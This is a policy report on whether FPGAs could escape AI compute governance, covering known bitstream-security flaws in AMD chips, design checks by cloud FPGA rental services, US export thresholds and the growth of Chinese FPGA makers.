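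The 7-series chips cannot be securely locked to approved configurations, because researchers broke both their encryption and their authentication in 2020. They are also the most powerful FPGAs with a complete open design flow, so people could keep using them for private computing whatever the law required of new chips. They are much less useful for AI than the faster UltraScale+ and Versal chips, so a program to register or retrofit existing boards could concentrate on boards that use those.

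### How well the protections have held

The failures in this table all concern FPGAs that Xilinx designed and AMD now sells.

| Date | Chips | What failed | Access needed | Repair and company response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 and after | Virtex-II Pro, Virtex-4, Virtex-5, Spartan-6 | Secrecy of the encryption key | Possession of the chip, measuring equipment | None for chips already sold; later families added countermeasures |
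| 2017 | Kintex-7 | Secrecy of encrypted bitstreams | Laboratory access to the silicon | None for existing chips; AMD now treats such attacks as outside the family's threat model |
| April 2020 | 7-series, Virtex-6 | Secrecy and authentication | Configuration interface, possibly from a distance | Only a new chip; Xilinx stressed the need for physical access |
| February 2024 | UltraScale, UltraScale+ | Signature checking, if encryption is optional | Ability to load a bitstream | Flaw is permanent; AMD recommends a fuse setting that blocks it |
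| June 2024 | Multi-die UltraScale and UltraScale+ | Authentication, sometimes secrecy | A bitstream made with unsafe settings | Safe settings; AMD issued an advisory |
| July 2025 | Multi-die 7-series, UltraScale and UltraScale+ | Secrecy of the loaded design | A dismantled chip package | AMD published a mitigation that it believes works |
| September 2025 | Artix-7, probably Kintex-7 | Secrecy of data in registers and memories | Possession of the chip | AMD suggests adding a protective circuit to the user's design |
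| February 2026 | 7-series | Secrecy of encrypted bitstreams | Laboratory access to the back of the silicon | AMD says to keep systems physically secure |
| September 2026 | Artix-7, in principle other 7-series and Zynq-7000 | Secrecy of some partial bitstreams | Laboratory access to the back of the silicon | AMD gives the same advice and suggests protective enclosures |

The early attacks required specialized equipment and skill. Attackers inferred secrets from physical side effects of the chip's operation, such as its power use. IOActive (2024) mentions that German researchers successfully attacked the encryption in Spartan-6, Virtex-4 and Virtex-5 chips this way. In 2017 a team in Berlin used optical instruments to recover decrypted configuration data from a Kintex-7.

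The 2020 flaw, known as Starbleed, could be exploited without such a laboratory. In *The Unpatchable Silicon*, Ender, Moradi and Paar reported a total loss of secrecy and authentication on 7-series and Virtex-6 chips through the configuration interface alone. Because the flaw is in the silicon, owners can remove it only by replacing the chip, as Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020) explains. Xilinx replied that the only proven attack required close physical access, according to All About Circuits. Electronic Design's *Starbleed FPGA Hacks Aren’t as Bad as You Think* (2020) also described the danger as overstated. That may be fair when the attacker is an outsider and the board is locked away, but it is little comfort to a regulator whose adversary already has physical access to the board.

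UltraScale corrected that weakness, but *JustSTART* (Ender, Hahn et al., 2024) described a way around UltraScale's signature check. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) confirmed that an attacker could load arbitrary bitstreams if the owner had turned on signatures without also making encryption compulsory. This failure is the most relevant to a mandate because a regulator would choose signatures. *JustSTART* classes the flaw as unpatchable, but AMD says that a fuse setting that forces encryption blocks the attack. A factory could apply this setting to every new chip, and the encryption key would need no special protection if the design isn't secret.

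The other flaw that allowed forgery was in AMD's design software, Vivado. According to AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale 3D ICs and UltraScale+ 3D ICs* (2024), Vivado sometimes encrypted bitstreams for multi-die chips with unsafe settings. Someone who obtained such a bitstream could forge others for any chip with the same key. If a regulator had put one shared key in thousands of FPGAs, anyone with one of these bitstreams could have forged others for all of them.

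Most of the newer failures exposed secrets without letting anyone load a new design. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* (2025) describes an attack that requires taking the package apart to read the configuration. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes one that exposes data a design is processing. The researchers who reported Chypnosis tested a protective circuit and found it effective, but AMD has not confirmed their result. In December 2025, AMD was still investigating whether its newer families, including Versal, were affected.

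Two groups found the weakness disclosed in February 2026. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) credits one of them. *Leakback CRC* (Seifert, Paar and colleagues, 2026) reports that their version of the attack recovers the complete circuit. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026) describes the September case, which affects designs that decrypt parts of themselves. Attacks like these would let a competitor study an approved design but would not produce a regulator's signature.

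AMD usually advises limiting physical access, which assumes that the owner wants to protect the chip. Under a mandate, that advice would be useless unless the factory sealed the chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Updates also depend on the owner's cooperation. AMD's *Missing Use of the Secure Flag in Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Trusted Firmware* reports that the company fixed a separate flaw in the firmware of its Zynq UltraScale+ chips with new software in November 2025. Owners have good reason to install an update that keeps intruders out, but little reason to install one that repairs a lock meant to restrict them.

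### One board or thousands

A lock could fail on individual boards and still keep people from building large clusters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides the likely attackers into companies, well-funded groups and states. Companies would mostly look for flaws in software and license checks. Well-funded groups could buy equipment for side-channel attacks and use it on selected chips. States could edit a chip's circuits in a specialized laboratory, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips one by one.

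Bunnie Studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security* gives rough costs. A laboratory with a few million dollars' worth of equipment has a good chance of extracting a stored key from almost any chip. The hardest part is finding where the key is. Once someone knows its location for a given model, extracting the key from each further chip takes days and costs tens of thousands of dollars. As calculated earlier, matching the peak 16-bit arithmetic of one A100 would take 59 of AMD's V80 boards. Even at $10,000 a chip, unlocking them would cost $590,000, far more than an A100.

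That estimate applies to locks with a different secret key in each chip. If all the chips held the same key, extracting it from one would unlock them all. Separate keys avoid this, but the regulator would have to encrypt each approved design once for every FPGA. Signatures avoid both problems, since the chip contains no secret that an attacker could use to approve a design. The attacker would have to alter the hardware or find a flaw in the checking circuit.

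Such flaws are the greater danger because they can cost almost nothing to exploit on each additional board. Starbleed and the 2024 flaw were both of this type, and together they affected 7-series, UltraScale and UltraScale+. The lack of a similar case for Versal or for Altera's chips is only weak evidence that their locks are stronger, because the 7-series is among the most thoroughly studied FPGAs. Bunnie Studios cautions against treating the lack of a known attack as proof of security.

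Ansari argues that governance hardware only needs to make tampering more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and to ensure that tampering by a state leaves evidence inspectors can find. A lock on FPGAs could meet that standard against physical attacks. It would do worse if the circuit that checks configurations had a flaw, because an owner might exploit the flaw without leaving a mark on the chip. The regulator would then have to rely on inspecting what the boards were running.

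### The case for open configuration

Chip developers would bear much of the burden of a lock. They use FPGAs to test a design before paying for manufacture, and they change the design constantly. NCC Group, a security consultancy, notes that FPGAs help people develop open hardware such as RISC-V processors and OpenTitan. OpenTitan is the kind of security chip that on-chip controls need, so slow approval could delay the controls themselves. Developers would also have to show unfinished and possibly valuable designs to whoever granted approval.

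Locking FPGAs could also stop owners of long-lived equipment from repairing it. FPGAs run industrial control systems and mobile-phone base stations, which can stay in service for decades, and their owners may need to fix a fault long after the manufacturer has stopped supporting the chip. If the signing service had closed or lost its keys by then, they couldn't load the fix, even though they had the design and the tools.

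The strongest objection to locking FPGAs comes from people who use them because they don't trust manufacturers or governments. Precursor, a handheld device from Andrew Huang's company Bunnie Studios, has a 7-series FPGA in place of an ordinary processor. The user builds the processor from public RTL and loads it onto the FPGA. Few people can check that a finished processor contains only the circuits it should, and checking usually destroys the chip. Huang's *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* concludes that open hardware is no more trustworthy than closed hardware, because couriers, customs officials or warehouse workers could tamper with a device before it reaches the buyer.

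Huang points out in *Precursor* that an FPGA helps because its circuit can be left undecided until the user has the device. The user can inspect the bitstream and repair the processor later. According to DSHR's Blog (2020), Huang also relies on placing the logic at random. Someone who had hidden a backdoor in the FPGA's fixed silicon couldn't predict which part of the processor would end up next to it. A list of approved bitstreams would rule out random placement, which gives each user a different bitstream. The regulator could sign each bitstream individually, but then the user would have to send it the layout that was meant to be unpredictable.

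Control of the keys is another point of conflict. A Precursor generates its own encryption key and burns it into the fuses, so the factory never has it. *Breaking the Trust Dependence on Third Party Processes for Reconfigurable Secure Hardware* likewise proposes that the FPGA create and maintain its keys internally. Bunnie Studios chose the 7-series partly because years of study had found no hidden key stores or special access for law enforcement. If the fuses held a regulator's key, the user would have to trust everyone with access to the matching private key never to sign a malicious design.

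### Narrower locks

Applying the lock only to the largest FPGAs would weaken many of these objections. A simple RISC-V core fits on even a small FPGA, so a Precursor or a typical machine controller could use a chip far below any sensible threshold. The threshold would have to be based on memory bandwidth as well as size. Someone could still combine small boards, but matching the 460 gigabytes per second of a U280 would take 36 boards, each with a 7-series chip and one bank of DDR3 memory, connected by fast links. The lock would still affect researchers who need large FPGAs, but the regulator could give universities their own signing keys and hold them responsible for what they approve. UltraScale chips already carry a unique 96-bit identifier, which would make it easier to register the boards each university controls.

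Another possibility is to lock only some of the hard blocks and leave the lookup tables open. Companies already sell processors with features that stay off until the customer pays, and Ansari cites Intel On Demand. Ansari also describes a proposal from RAND, a research organization, under which a GPU would fall to 1% of its performance when its license expired. The same rule applied to a U280's memory controller would leave 4.6 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, enough for about one token per second with a 4-gigabyte model. Users could still load any circuit, including their own processor, and the regulator wouldn't have to approve bitstreams. But many ordinary users of fast memory would need licenses too, because a memory controller can't distinguish a language model from a radar system or a network switch.

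The least restrictive option is to let the owner load any configuration and have the FPGA report which one it is running. Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025) describes platform attestation, in which the FPGA issues a signed measurement of its current bitstream. An outside party compares this with measurements of known designs. Data-center operators could use it to show that their boards were running declared designs, without waiting for permission each time they changed one. The measurement doesn't show what an unknown design does, so the regulator would still have to ask the owner.

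## Checking designs before they run on rented FPGAs

Cloud providers that rent out FPGAs already have an approval process close to the one a lock would require. The customer submits a compiled circuit, and the provider checks it and generates the bitstream. A government could add its own rules at that point without changing any chip. But providers currently check for circuits that might damage hardware or spy on other customers, which are much easier to recognize than an AI accelerator.

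### How Amazon handles a design

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents FPGAs through a service called F2. AWS divides each FPGA into two parts. One is the shell, a circuit that AWS supplies to run the connection to the host computer. The other holds the customer's logic and gets 88% of the chip's resources, according to AWS. Customers can choose among released versions of the shell, but they have to build their design around one.

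The customer compiles the design with AMD's Vivado on a rented machine or their own. Vivado normally finishes by writing a bitstream, but for F2 it stops one step earlier and writes a design checkpoint, a file that contains the whole compiled circuit. According to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide*, the customer uploads this file and asks AWS to turn it into an image that the FPGA can load. This conversion can take hours for a large design.

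AWS first confirms that the file matches its stated hash and that the customer has chosen a valid shell version and clock settings. It then applies design rules while generating the bitstream. AWS bars customers from using 15 built-in components, including the voltage and temperature sensors, the port that reveals the chip's unique identifier, and the ports through which a running design could rewrite the FPGA's configuration. It also rejects any combinatorial loop, a path through the logic that returns to its starting point without passing through a clocked storage element. Designs that use the high-bandwidth memory must connect it to a monitor in the shell, or AWS won't create the image.

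If the design passes, AWS encrypts and signs the image and gives the customer an identifier, which the customer's server uses to request the image through a management channel in the shell. The shell remains active while the design runs. AWS says the shell resets the high-bandwidth memory if the design tries to reach an undefined address in the memory controller. AWS switches off the design's clocks if the design draws more power than the server can reliably supply, according to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Image (AFI) Management Tools*.

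Withdrawing an approved design is harder than refusing a new one. The owner of an image can share it with other accounts or make it public, and deleting it doesn't affect FPGAs that have already loaded it. A regulator that wanted to stop a design would also need AWS to clear those FPGAs.

### Microsoft and Alibaba

Microsoft's *FPGA attestation for Azure NP-Series VMs (Preview)*, written around 2022, describes a similar process. Customers first apply for permission to use the validation service, then upload a netlist, which the service checks in three parallel phases. A 300-megabyte file took about 30 minutes and a 1.6-gigabyte one an hour. If the design passes, the customer gets back the bitstream and a set of logs.

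One of Microsoft's rules comes closer to what a regulator of AI computing might want. Microsoft says the service rejects any design that connects to the network ports on the FPGA card. Without those ports, FPGAs can exchange data only through their host computers, which makes it harder to combine many of them into one machine. The rule is also easy to enforce, because the ports are at known places on the chip and the software only has to check whether anything connects to them.

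The Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud took the opposite approach to networking. Its F3 service, launched in 2018, offered up to 16 FPGAs in one rented server. The company says the links run at 600 gigabits per second between the two FPGAs on a card and 400 gigabits per second between cards. The submission process resembles Amazon's. Customers build their designs around a fixed shell, and Alibaba Cloud accepts only checkpoint files, not finished bitstreams. It says it verifies the submitted netlists but does not list the rules it applies.

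| Service | FPGA | Direct links between cards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS F2 | UltraScale+ with high-bandwidth memory | None | On offer in August 2026 |
| Microsoft NP-series | UltraScale+ | Customers may not use them | Closes May 31, 2027 |
| Alibaba F3 | UltraScale+ | 400 gigabits per second | Uncertain |

AWS says it closed F1, the predecessor of F2, on December 20, 2025. By then it had extended F2 to Frankfurt, Tokyo, Seoul and central Canada, according to *Amazon EC2 F2 instances are now generally available* (2025). Microsoft stopped selling long-term reservations for its FPGA servers in April 2026 and is advising customers to move to GPUs. It is harder to tell what customers could rent from Chinese services in late 2026. Alibaba Cloud's *Use faascmd*, the manual for its submission tool, dates from November 2023, and Huawei Cloud's *FPGA 加速云服务器 FACS 用户指南*, which describes a similar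 service, dates from 2024.

### Finding dangerous circuits

The ban on combinatorial loops mainly protects against electrical problems. A loop with an odd number of inverters keeps oscillating because each change in its signal comes back inverted. Thousands of these oscillators switching at once can draw enough power to crash the FPGA or possibly damage it. In 2020, Tuan La and colleagues found that oscillators filling 3% of the logic on a small FPGA board could use up the board's entire power budget.

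A design can also use oscillators for spying. Their speed varies slightly with the supply voltage, which depends on what nearby circuits are doing, so counting oscillations could give hints about a neighbor's secret data. This is most dangerous when two customers share one FPGA. The large providers normally give each customer a whole FPGA, so the remaining risk comes from neighbors that share a power supply.

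A scanner can find a combinatorial loop by following the netlist's wires from cell to cell and checking whether it returns to a cell without passing through a clocked storage element. The work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the circuit, so the check is practical even for very large designs.

But the rule doesn't catch everything, because a circuit can waste a lot of power without containing a forbidden loop. Researchers crashed FPGAs in AWS's F1 service with designs that had passed all of its checks. La and colleagues built FPGADefender to address this wider problem. It scans bitstreams for many kinds of oscillator, short circuits, and wires that tap signals outside the customer's own area. Because it doesn't need the netlist, a customer could keep that private.

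Other scanners learn from examples. MaliGNNoma, which Lilas Alrahis and colleagues published in 2024, uses a neural network trained on netlists labeled as malicious or harmless. It classified 98.24% of configurations correctly, and 97.88% of those it flagged were malicious. It also caught some attacks that earlier scanners had missed, hidden in ordinary-looking circuits such as encryption hardware.

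The second figure would be much lower in a real cloud, where nearly all designs are harmless. Suppose a scanner catches 98% of forbidden designs and wrongly flags 2% of permitted ones. If 20 out of 10,000 submissions are forbidden, it would catch about 20 and also flag about 200 permitted designs. Someone would have to review all 220, or the provider would reject about ten permitted designs for every forbidden one.

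### Recognizing an AI accelerator

A provider can easily see some signs of an AI accelerator. Each F2 FPGA has 9,024 hard blocks for multiplication, according to AWS's *Now Available*. A checkpoint shows how many of these blocks a design uses, whether they form a regular grid and whether the grid connects to the high-bandwidth memory. A provider could send any design with a large grid for review.

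This test would miss some of the designs best suited to FPGAs. Yang and colleagues' accelerator leaves most of its chip's multipliers unused, and He and colleagues' accelerator relies mainly on table lookups. The test would also flag many permitted designs. AWS promotes F2 for video processing and for satellite communication, which uses the same multipliers heavily.

Software can do better by identifying the parts of a circuit. In 2021, Alrahis and colleagues tested GNN-RE, which assigns each gate in an unlabeled netlist to a module. On average, it assigned 98.82% of gates correctly across standard benchmarks and circuits not used in its training. But the modules were basic ones, such as adders and multipliers. Accelerators and radar processors both consist largely of these, so someone would still have to decide what the whole design was for.

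A provider could also compare each submission with known accelerators such as NVDLA and Gemmini. Rozhin Yasaei and colleagues built GNN4IP, a tool for detecting stolen designs, which judged with 96% accuracy whether one circuit in their collection was a copy of another. Such comparisons would help catch people who submit a published design unchanged. They would be less useful against new designs, which AI agents have made much cheaper to produce.

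No scanner can work out what every circuit does. A multiplier for two 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits, which allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. Engineers avoid this by using the circuit's structure to prove that it matches a reference, but they don't always have a reference, and no known method works quickly on every circuit. Designs with memory are harder to check because their output also depends on earlier inputs. Even a complete description of a circuit's arithmetic would not show whether the numbers it processes came from a language model or a weather forecast.

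Soft cores are the clearest case. The netlist of a RISC-V processor is the same whether its owner means to run a text editor or a small language model, because the software is loaded after the provider has approved the circuit. Soft cores are poor at AI work, however, which makes them less of a concern for regulators. The peak rate of the open GPU Vortex on a large FPGA was about a thousandth of what an F2 FPGA's multipliers can do. Programmable accelerators are a bigger concern because they can be fast, and their designs also don't reveal which model they will run.

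A ban on accelerator designs would burden companies that test chip designs before manufacture, as a lock on FPGAs would. AWS advertises F2 for this use, among others.

### Trade secrets

Customers already trust AWS with their whole circuit, because the checkpoint contains it. Encryption protects the file from outsiders, but AWS must be able to read it to produce the bitstream. Amazon also designs AI accelerators, so a startup that tests a competing chip on F2 is giving its design to a rival. At present, AWS only has to check the design against fixed rules. Software that worked out what each circuit did would produce the information the startup wants to protect, and a regulator might ask to keep that information.

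Alibaba has tried to give designers more secrecy. Its marketplace lets customers use another company's design without seeing the netlist. In 2018 it also planned to encrypt the original files so that even Alibaba couldn't decrypt them without the user's key. That would reassure designers, but it would also prevent Alibaba from examining stored designs when the rules changed.

A compromise would be to check the design separately from loading it. In one academic proposal, a small trusted circuit on the FPGA decrypts the customer's bitstream and loads it only if its hash matches one from the provider. The provider then knows that the FPGA is running the approved design. A person or program must still examine the design before issuing the hash, but an independent laboratory that doesn't compete with the customer could do this.

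### Monitoring use instead of designs

A provider could avoid much of this by monitoring the FPGA while it runs. AWS already responds to excessive power use, and all data between the FPGA and its host passes through the shell. The monitor on the high-bandwidth memory only checks for forbidden addresses, but AWS could presumably extend it to count how much data the design reads.

Text generation would leave a fairly distinctive record. At 115 tokens per second, an FPGA running a 4-gigabyte model reads all 4 gigabytes about every 9 milliseconds, while only a few bytes per token need to go back to the host. However, a search through a large database held in the same memory could look similar, and AWS also advertises graph databases as a use. Power use is even less specific, because any busy design draws a lot of power. These measurements could justify questioning the customer but not shutting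 the design down automatically.

The rental records may be more useful than either the netlist or the measurements. The provider knows who is paying, how many FPGAs they are renting and for how long. A rule requiring customers to explain very large rentals would draw attention to anyone assembling enough FPGAs to train a model, and nobody would have to interpret a circuit. It would not reveal what one person was doing with one FPGA.

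### How much computing this would cover

Rented FPGAs offer little computing power compared with AI data centers. AWS gives the peak rate of an F2 FPGA as 28 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 22 of them match one A100. The number of FPGAs in the cloud isn't public. The best indication is that the drug company AstraZeneca used thousands of F1 servers, each with at least one FPGA, to process genetic data. If, as a rough guess, all providers together rent out 5,000 to 50,000 FPGAs as fast as those in F2, their combined peak rate equals that of about 220 to 2,200 A100s.

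Training is therefore not the main concern. A run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days would take about 115,000 F2 FPGAs at 40% of their peak rate, more than twice the upper guess. Even that estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough and the FPGAs could exchange data fast enough, although F2 has no direct links between cards.

Running existing models is more realistic. An F2 FPGA has about the same memory bandwidth as AMD's U280 board, so it could generate text for a single user about as fast. A few thousand people could have private models this way. But the same provider will usually rent them a GPU, which needs no circuit design, so they have little reason to choose an FPGA unless the rules are stricter for GPUs.

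Anyone who buys a board avoids the provider's checks. Strict rules for rented FPGAs would give people who want to hide their designs a reason to buy their own boards, and a government could extend the checks to those boards only by locking the chips or controlling who may buy them.

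## Export controls on FPGAs and the growth of Chinese makers

Four American companies make nearly all of the world's FPGAs, so a government that wants to control who buys them has few sellers to regulate. The United States already restricts exports of the largest FPGAs, but its rules leave smaller ones almost unrestricted. Chinese companies, which would have no reason to follow an American locking rule, are also making larger FPGAs every few years.

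### Why so few companies make FPGAs

AMD had 51.69% of world FPGA sales in 2024, Altera 25.04%, Microchip 9.07% and Lattice 8.21%, or 94% in total, according to estimates by the research firm Gartner. The Shanghai FPGA maker Anlogic quotes these estimates in a share-sale prospectus, *2026 年度向特定对象发行 A 股股票募集说明书* (2026). MarketsandMarkets' *FPGA Manufacturers* adds a smaller American company, Achronix, and gives the five a combined share of 80–86%. The two research firms differ even more on market size. Gartner puts it at $5.7 billion in 2024, down 37% from the year before because customers were using up their inventories, while the MarketsandMarkets figures that Anlogic quotes add up to more than $10 billion for 2025.

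Newcomers struggle because an FPGA is useless without software that turns designs into bitstreams for it. Anlogic considers good software as hard to develop as the chip, and each large increase in the chip's size requires new methods of placement and routing. Customers also expect reliable supply, since the equipment they build may stay in use for 10 to 20 years, and anyone who changes supplier has to learn new tools and rebuild old designs. Anlogic spent 66% of its 2025 revenue on research and development. When the American startup Rapid Silicon announced chips with 50,000 to 250,000 logic cells, Moyer, in *FPGA Startup Rapid Silicon Enters Market*, noted how many earlier entrants had failed. (A logic cell is roughly one lookup table and its flip-flop, though makers count them differently.)

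### The American thresholds

The main US control on FPGAs is entry 3A001.a.7 of the export rules. In the August 2026 edition, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026), it covers any FPGA that meets either of two tests:

- It has more than 700 single-ended digital inputs and outputs, meaning connections that each carry a signal on one wire.
- Its transceivers, the circuits for fast serial links, can together send 500 gigabits per second or more in one direction. This is the number of transceivers multiplied by the peak rate of each.

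Three FPGAs show where those lines fall:

| FPGA | Logic cells | Inputs and outputs | Total transceiver rate | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice iCE40 HX8K | 7,680 | 206 | None | No |
| AMD Kintex-7 325T | 326,000 | 500 | 16 × 12.5 = 200 Gb/s | No |
| AMD Versal Premium VP1902 | 18.5 million | Over 2,000 | Over 4,000 Gb/s | Yes, on both tests |

An older version of the entry covered FPGAs with more than 30,000 usable logic gates, a size that even small modern parts exceed. The current version sets no limits on logic, multipliers or memory. It still covers FPGAs that run language models well, but only because they also have fast network links. AMD's VU37P, a 16 nm FPGA with high-bandwidth memory like the one on the U280 board, has 96 transceivers that each run at 32.75 gigabits per second, for a total of 3,144 gigabits per second. A maker could put the same memory on a chip with fewer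 transceivers and stay below the limit. The separate control on high-bandwidth memory would not apply either, because it exempts memory packaged with a logic chip whose main function is processing.

Small FPGAs can also need a license under another part of 3A001 if they are rated for use above 125°C, below −55°C or across the whole range between, unless they are designed for civilian cars or trains. Exporters can use two license exceptions to sell any of these FPGAs to most friendly countries, but not to China or Russia.

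Entry 3A090, which covers advanced AI chips, names field-programmable devices, but current FPGAs generally fall short of its performance thresholds. The FPGAs that AWS rents out perform 28 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a total processing performance (TPP) of 224, while the lowest threshold is 1,600. AMD's VCK5000 card, whose chip adds fixed AI engines, has a TPP of only 1,160 at its advertised 145 trillion operations per second. The entry also excludes any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

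The Chip Security Act uses the definition in 3A090, so a large FPGA could need a license for export to China but not a chip security mechanism. To bring FPGAs under the act, Congress or the Commerce Department would have to add a test based on something FPGAs have a lot of, such as memory bandwidth.

### Rules about the buyer

Other rules depend on who is buying. An exporter generally needs a license to send any American item to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Commerce added Fudan Microelectronics, a Chinese FPGA maker, to the list in September 2025. A separate rule restricts many less advanced chips when the exporter knows the buyer is a Chinese military user. Restrictions on Russia are much broader and have covered ordinary commercial chips since 2022.

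The newest rule, from November 2026, targets AI computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The bureau mentions no change to the FPGA thresholds in its summary, and most FPGAs are too slow at arithmetic to count as advanced chips under these provisions.

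These rules could keep large FPGA boards away from a foreign government or company, but they don't stop someone in the United States who wants ungoverned computing from buying an FPGA from a distributor.

### The Chinese makers

The four main Chinese makers all supply their own design software, so their customers don't depend on AMD or Altera for chips or tools.

| Company | Founded | Manufacturing | Design software | Stock market |
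|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pango | 2013 | 28 nm | Pango Design Suite | Unlisted, part-owned by the listed company Unigroup Guoxin |
| Anlogic | 2011 | 55 nm, 28 nm and a process with fin transistors | TangDynasty | Shanghai, since 2021 |
| Gowin | 2014 | 55 nm and 22 nm, at TSMC | Gowin EDA | Private in 2025 |
| Fudan Microelectronics | 1998 | 28 nm, with fin-transistor parts in development | Procise | Hong Kong and Shanghai |

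Anlogic owns no fab, but some of its 28 nm products are now made on a Chinese process. By the end of 2025, it had shipped more than 200 million chips to over 2,000 end customers. Most of the chips must have been small and cheap, since its revenue from 2019 to 2025 totaled about 4 billion yuan, or roughly 20 yuan (under $3) per chip.

The Chinese companies' top FPGAs are far behind AMD's. The next table uses the makers' own figures, some of them rounded.

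| FPGA | Logic cells | Multiplier blocks | Fastest transceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD VP1902 | 18.5 million | 6,864 | 112 Gb/s |
| Fudan, largest 28 nm part | About 700,000 | About 3,600 | 13.1 Gb/s |
| Pango PG2T390H | About 390,000 | 840 | About 12.5 Gb/s |
| Gowin GW5AT-138 | 138,000 | 298 | 12.5 Gb/s |

Anlogic says only that its large FPGAs have several hundred thousand logic cells. AMD's VP1902 has about 26 times as much logic as the largest of these Chinese parts. Its lead in multipliers is smaller because AMD built it for testing other companies' chip designs, which takes a great deal of logic.

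To narrow the gap, Anlogic plans to spend part of the 1.26 billion yuan (about $175 million) it hopes to raise from the share sale on a family of FPGAs that combine several dies in one package. The design can be scaled beyond 4 million logic cells and has transceivers that run at 64 gigabits per second. Xilinx reached 2 million logic cells this way in 2011, using four 28 nm dies. Anlogic's project will take three years and was still at an early stage in May 2026. If it succeeds, the company will have a chip in about 2029 with less than a quarter of the logic that AMD offered in 2023. Anlogic warns in its prospectus that the development could fail.

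Manufacturing could be an obstacle, because the largest parts need fin transistors. American rules require foundries and packagers to presume that a chip made with such transistors is a restricted AI chip unless they have evidence otherwise, such as a count of fewer than 30 billion transistors. AMD's VU19P has 9 million logic cells and 35 billion transistors, so at the same ratio a chip with 4 million cells would have about 16 billion and could overcome the presumption. However, the November rule left designers in restricted countries with fewer ways to do so. Anlogic could turn to a Chinese foundry, but it would have to compete for capacity with companies making AI accelerators.

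### How much of its own demand China supplies

Chinese makers' share of China's FPGA market has grown from a very low level. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimated that Anlogic, the leading Chinese supplier in 2019, accounted for about 6% of the FPGAs sold in China that year but only 0.9% of the revenue.

Gartner's figures for 2024 suggest a rough upper limit of about 18% on Chinese makers' share of China's FPGA demand by value. All companies outside the American four sold about $340 million worth of FPGAs. The limit assumes that these companies were all Chinese and sold only at home, and that China bought a third of the world's FPGAs. The true share could be higher if Gartner missed military sales, which are hard for outsiders to count.

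Trade data don't show China's FPGA imports separately, because the international customs codes group FPGAs with other chips. China imported $385.6 billion worth of chips of all kinds in 2024 and had a chip trade deficit of $226.1 billion, according to customs figures cited by Anlogic. The research firm TechInsights estimated that China made 23% of the chips it used in 2023. China therefore appears to be somewhat less self-sufficient in FPGAs than in chips overall.

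### Whether export controls caused the growth

Some observers believe that American controls created the competitors they were supposed to hold back. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (Yicai Global) reports that Chinese designers of AI chips turned to domestic suppliers and developed more technology themselves after the November 2026 rule. Anlogic also lists the controls among the main reasons customers want Chinese FPGAs, though as a company selling shares, it has an interest in emphasizing that demand.

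But China's FPGA industry is older than the toughest controls. All four companies existed before the United States put Huawei, a large buyer of FPGAs, on the Entity List in 2019. In May 2017 the Chinese government named FPGAs as a priority for chip design, and Shanghai's 2021 development plans repeated the goal. In 2024 the city also offered support to companies using Chinese FPGAs for the first time. State money is also important. Three government-backed shareholders, the largest of which is Huada Semiconductor, own about 40% of Anlogic.

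The kind of chip that Chinese companies sell also suggests other causes for their growth. They have done best with 55 nm and 28 nm parts, most of which American companies can still sell to ordinary Chinese customers without a license. If controls were the main cause, sales should have grown fastest among the large FPGAs that China has trouble importing. The market for older parts is also large. MarketsandMarkets estimates, as quoted by Anlogic, that FPGAs made at 20 to 90 nm brought in $5.5 billion in 2025, more than those at 16 nm and below.

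Anlogic's revenue is mixed evidence that export controls help Chinese FPGA makers grow. It rose from about 120 million yuan in 2019 to just over 1 billion in 2022, during both new American restrictions and a worldwide chip shortage. It then fell to 701 million in 2023, 652 million in 2024 and 520 million in 2025, even though Washington tightened its controls several times in those years. Anlogic lost 272 million yuan in 2025, which it blames on weak demand and high research spending.

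However, the company did better than the market in 2024. Its revenue fell by 7% while world FPGA sales fell by 37%, so its share of the world market rose from about 1.1% to 1.6%. Customers who fear a future ban may also replace American chips that they can still buy legally. For example, Anlogic reports that electricity-grid companies want an entirely Chinese supply chain. A license threshold would not change that preference.

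The most plausible explanation is that industrial policy and demand for cheap parts built China's FPGA industry, and that controls then gave customers a reason to accept less familiar chips and software. For the largest FPGAs, controls probably do more both to raise the value of Chinese replacements and to make them harder to manufacture.

### American FPGAs in Russian weapons

Russia's war in Ukraine has tested whether governments can keep small chips from a determined buyer. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), a report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense institute, lists at least 450 different foreign-made components found in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. Most of the components came from American companies. Investigators have also found Xilinx and Altera FPGAs in Russian missiles and drones.

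A chip in a wrecked missile doesn't prove that recent controls failed, because Russia may have bought it years earlier or taken it from other equipment. But Russia has continued to obtain Western chips through traders in other countries. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan responded with a shared list of the goods that Russia's arms makers need most, and the customs codes that cover FPGAs are in its top tier. Those codes also cover most other chips, so a customs officer can't tell from the code alone whether a shipment contains FPGAs.

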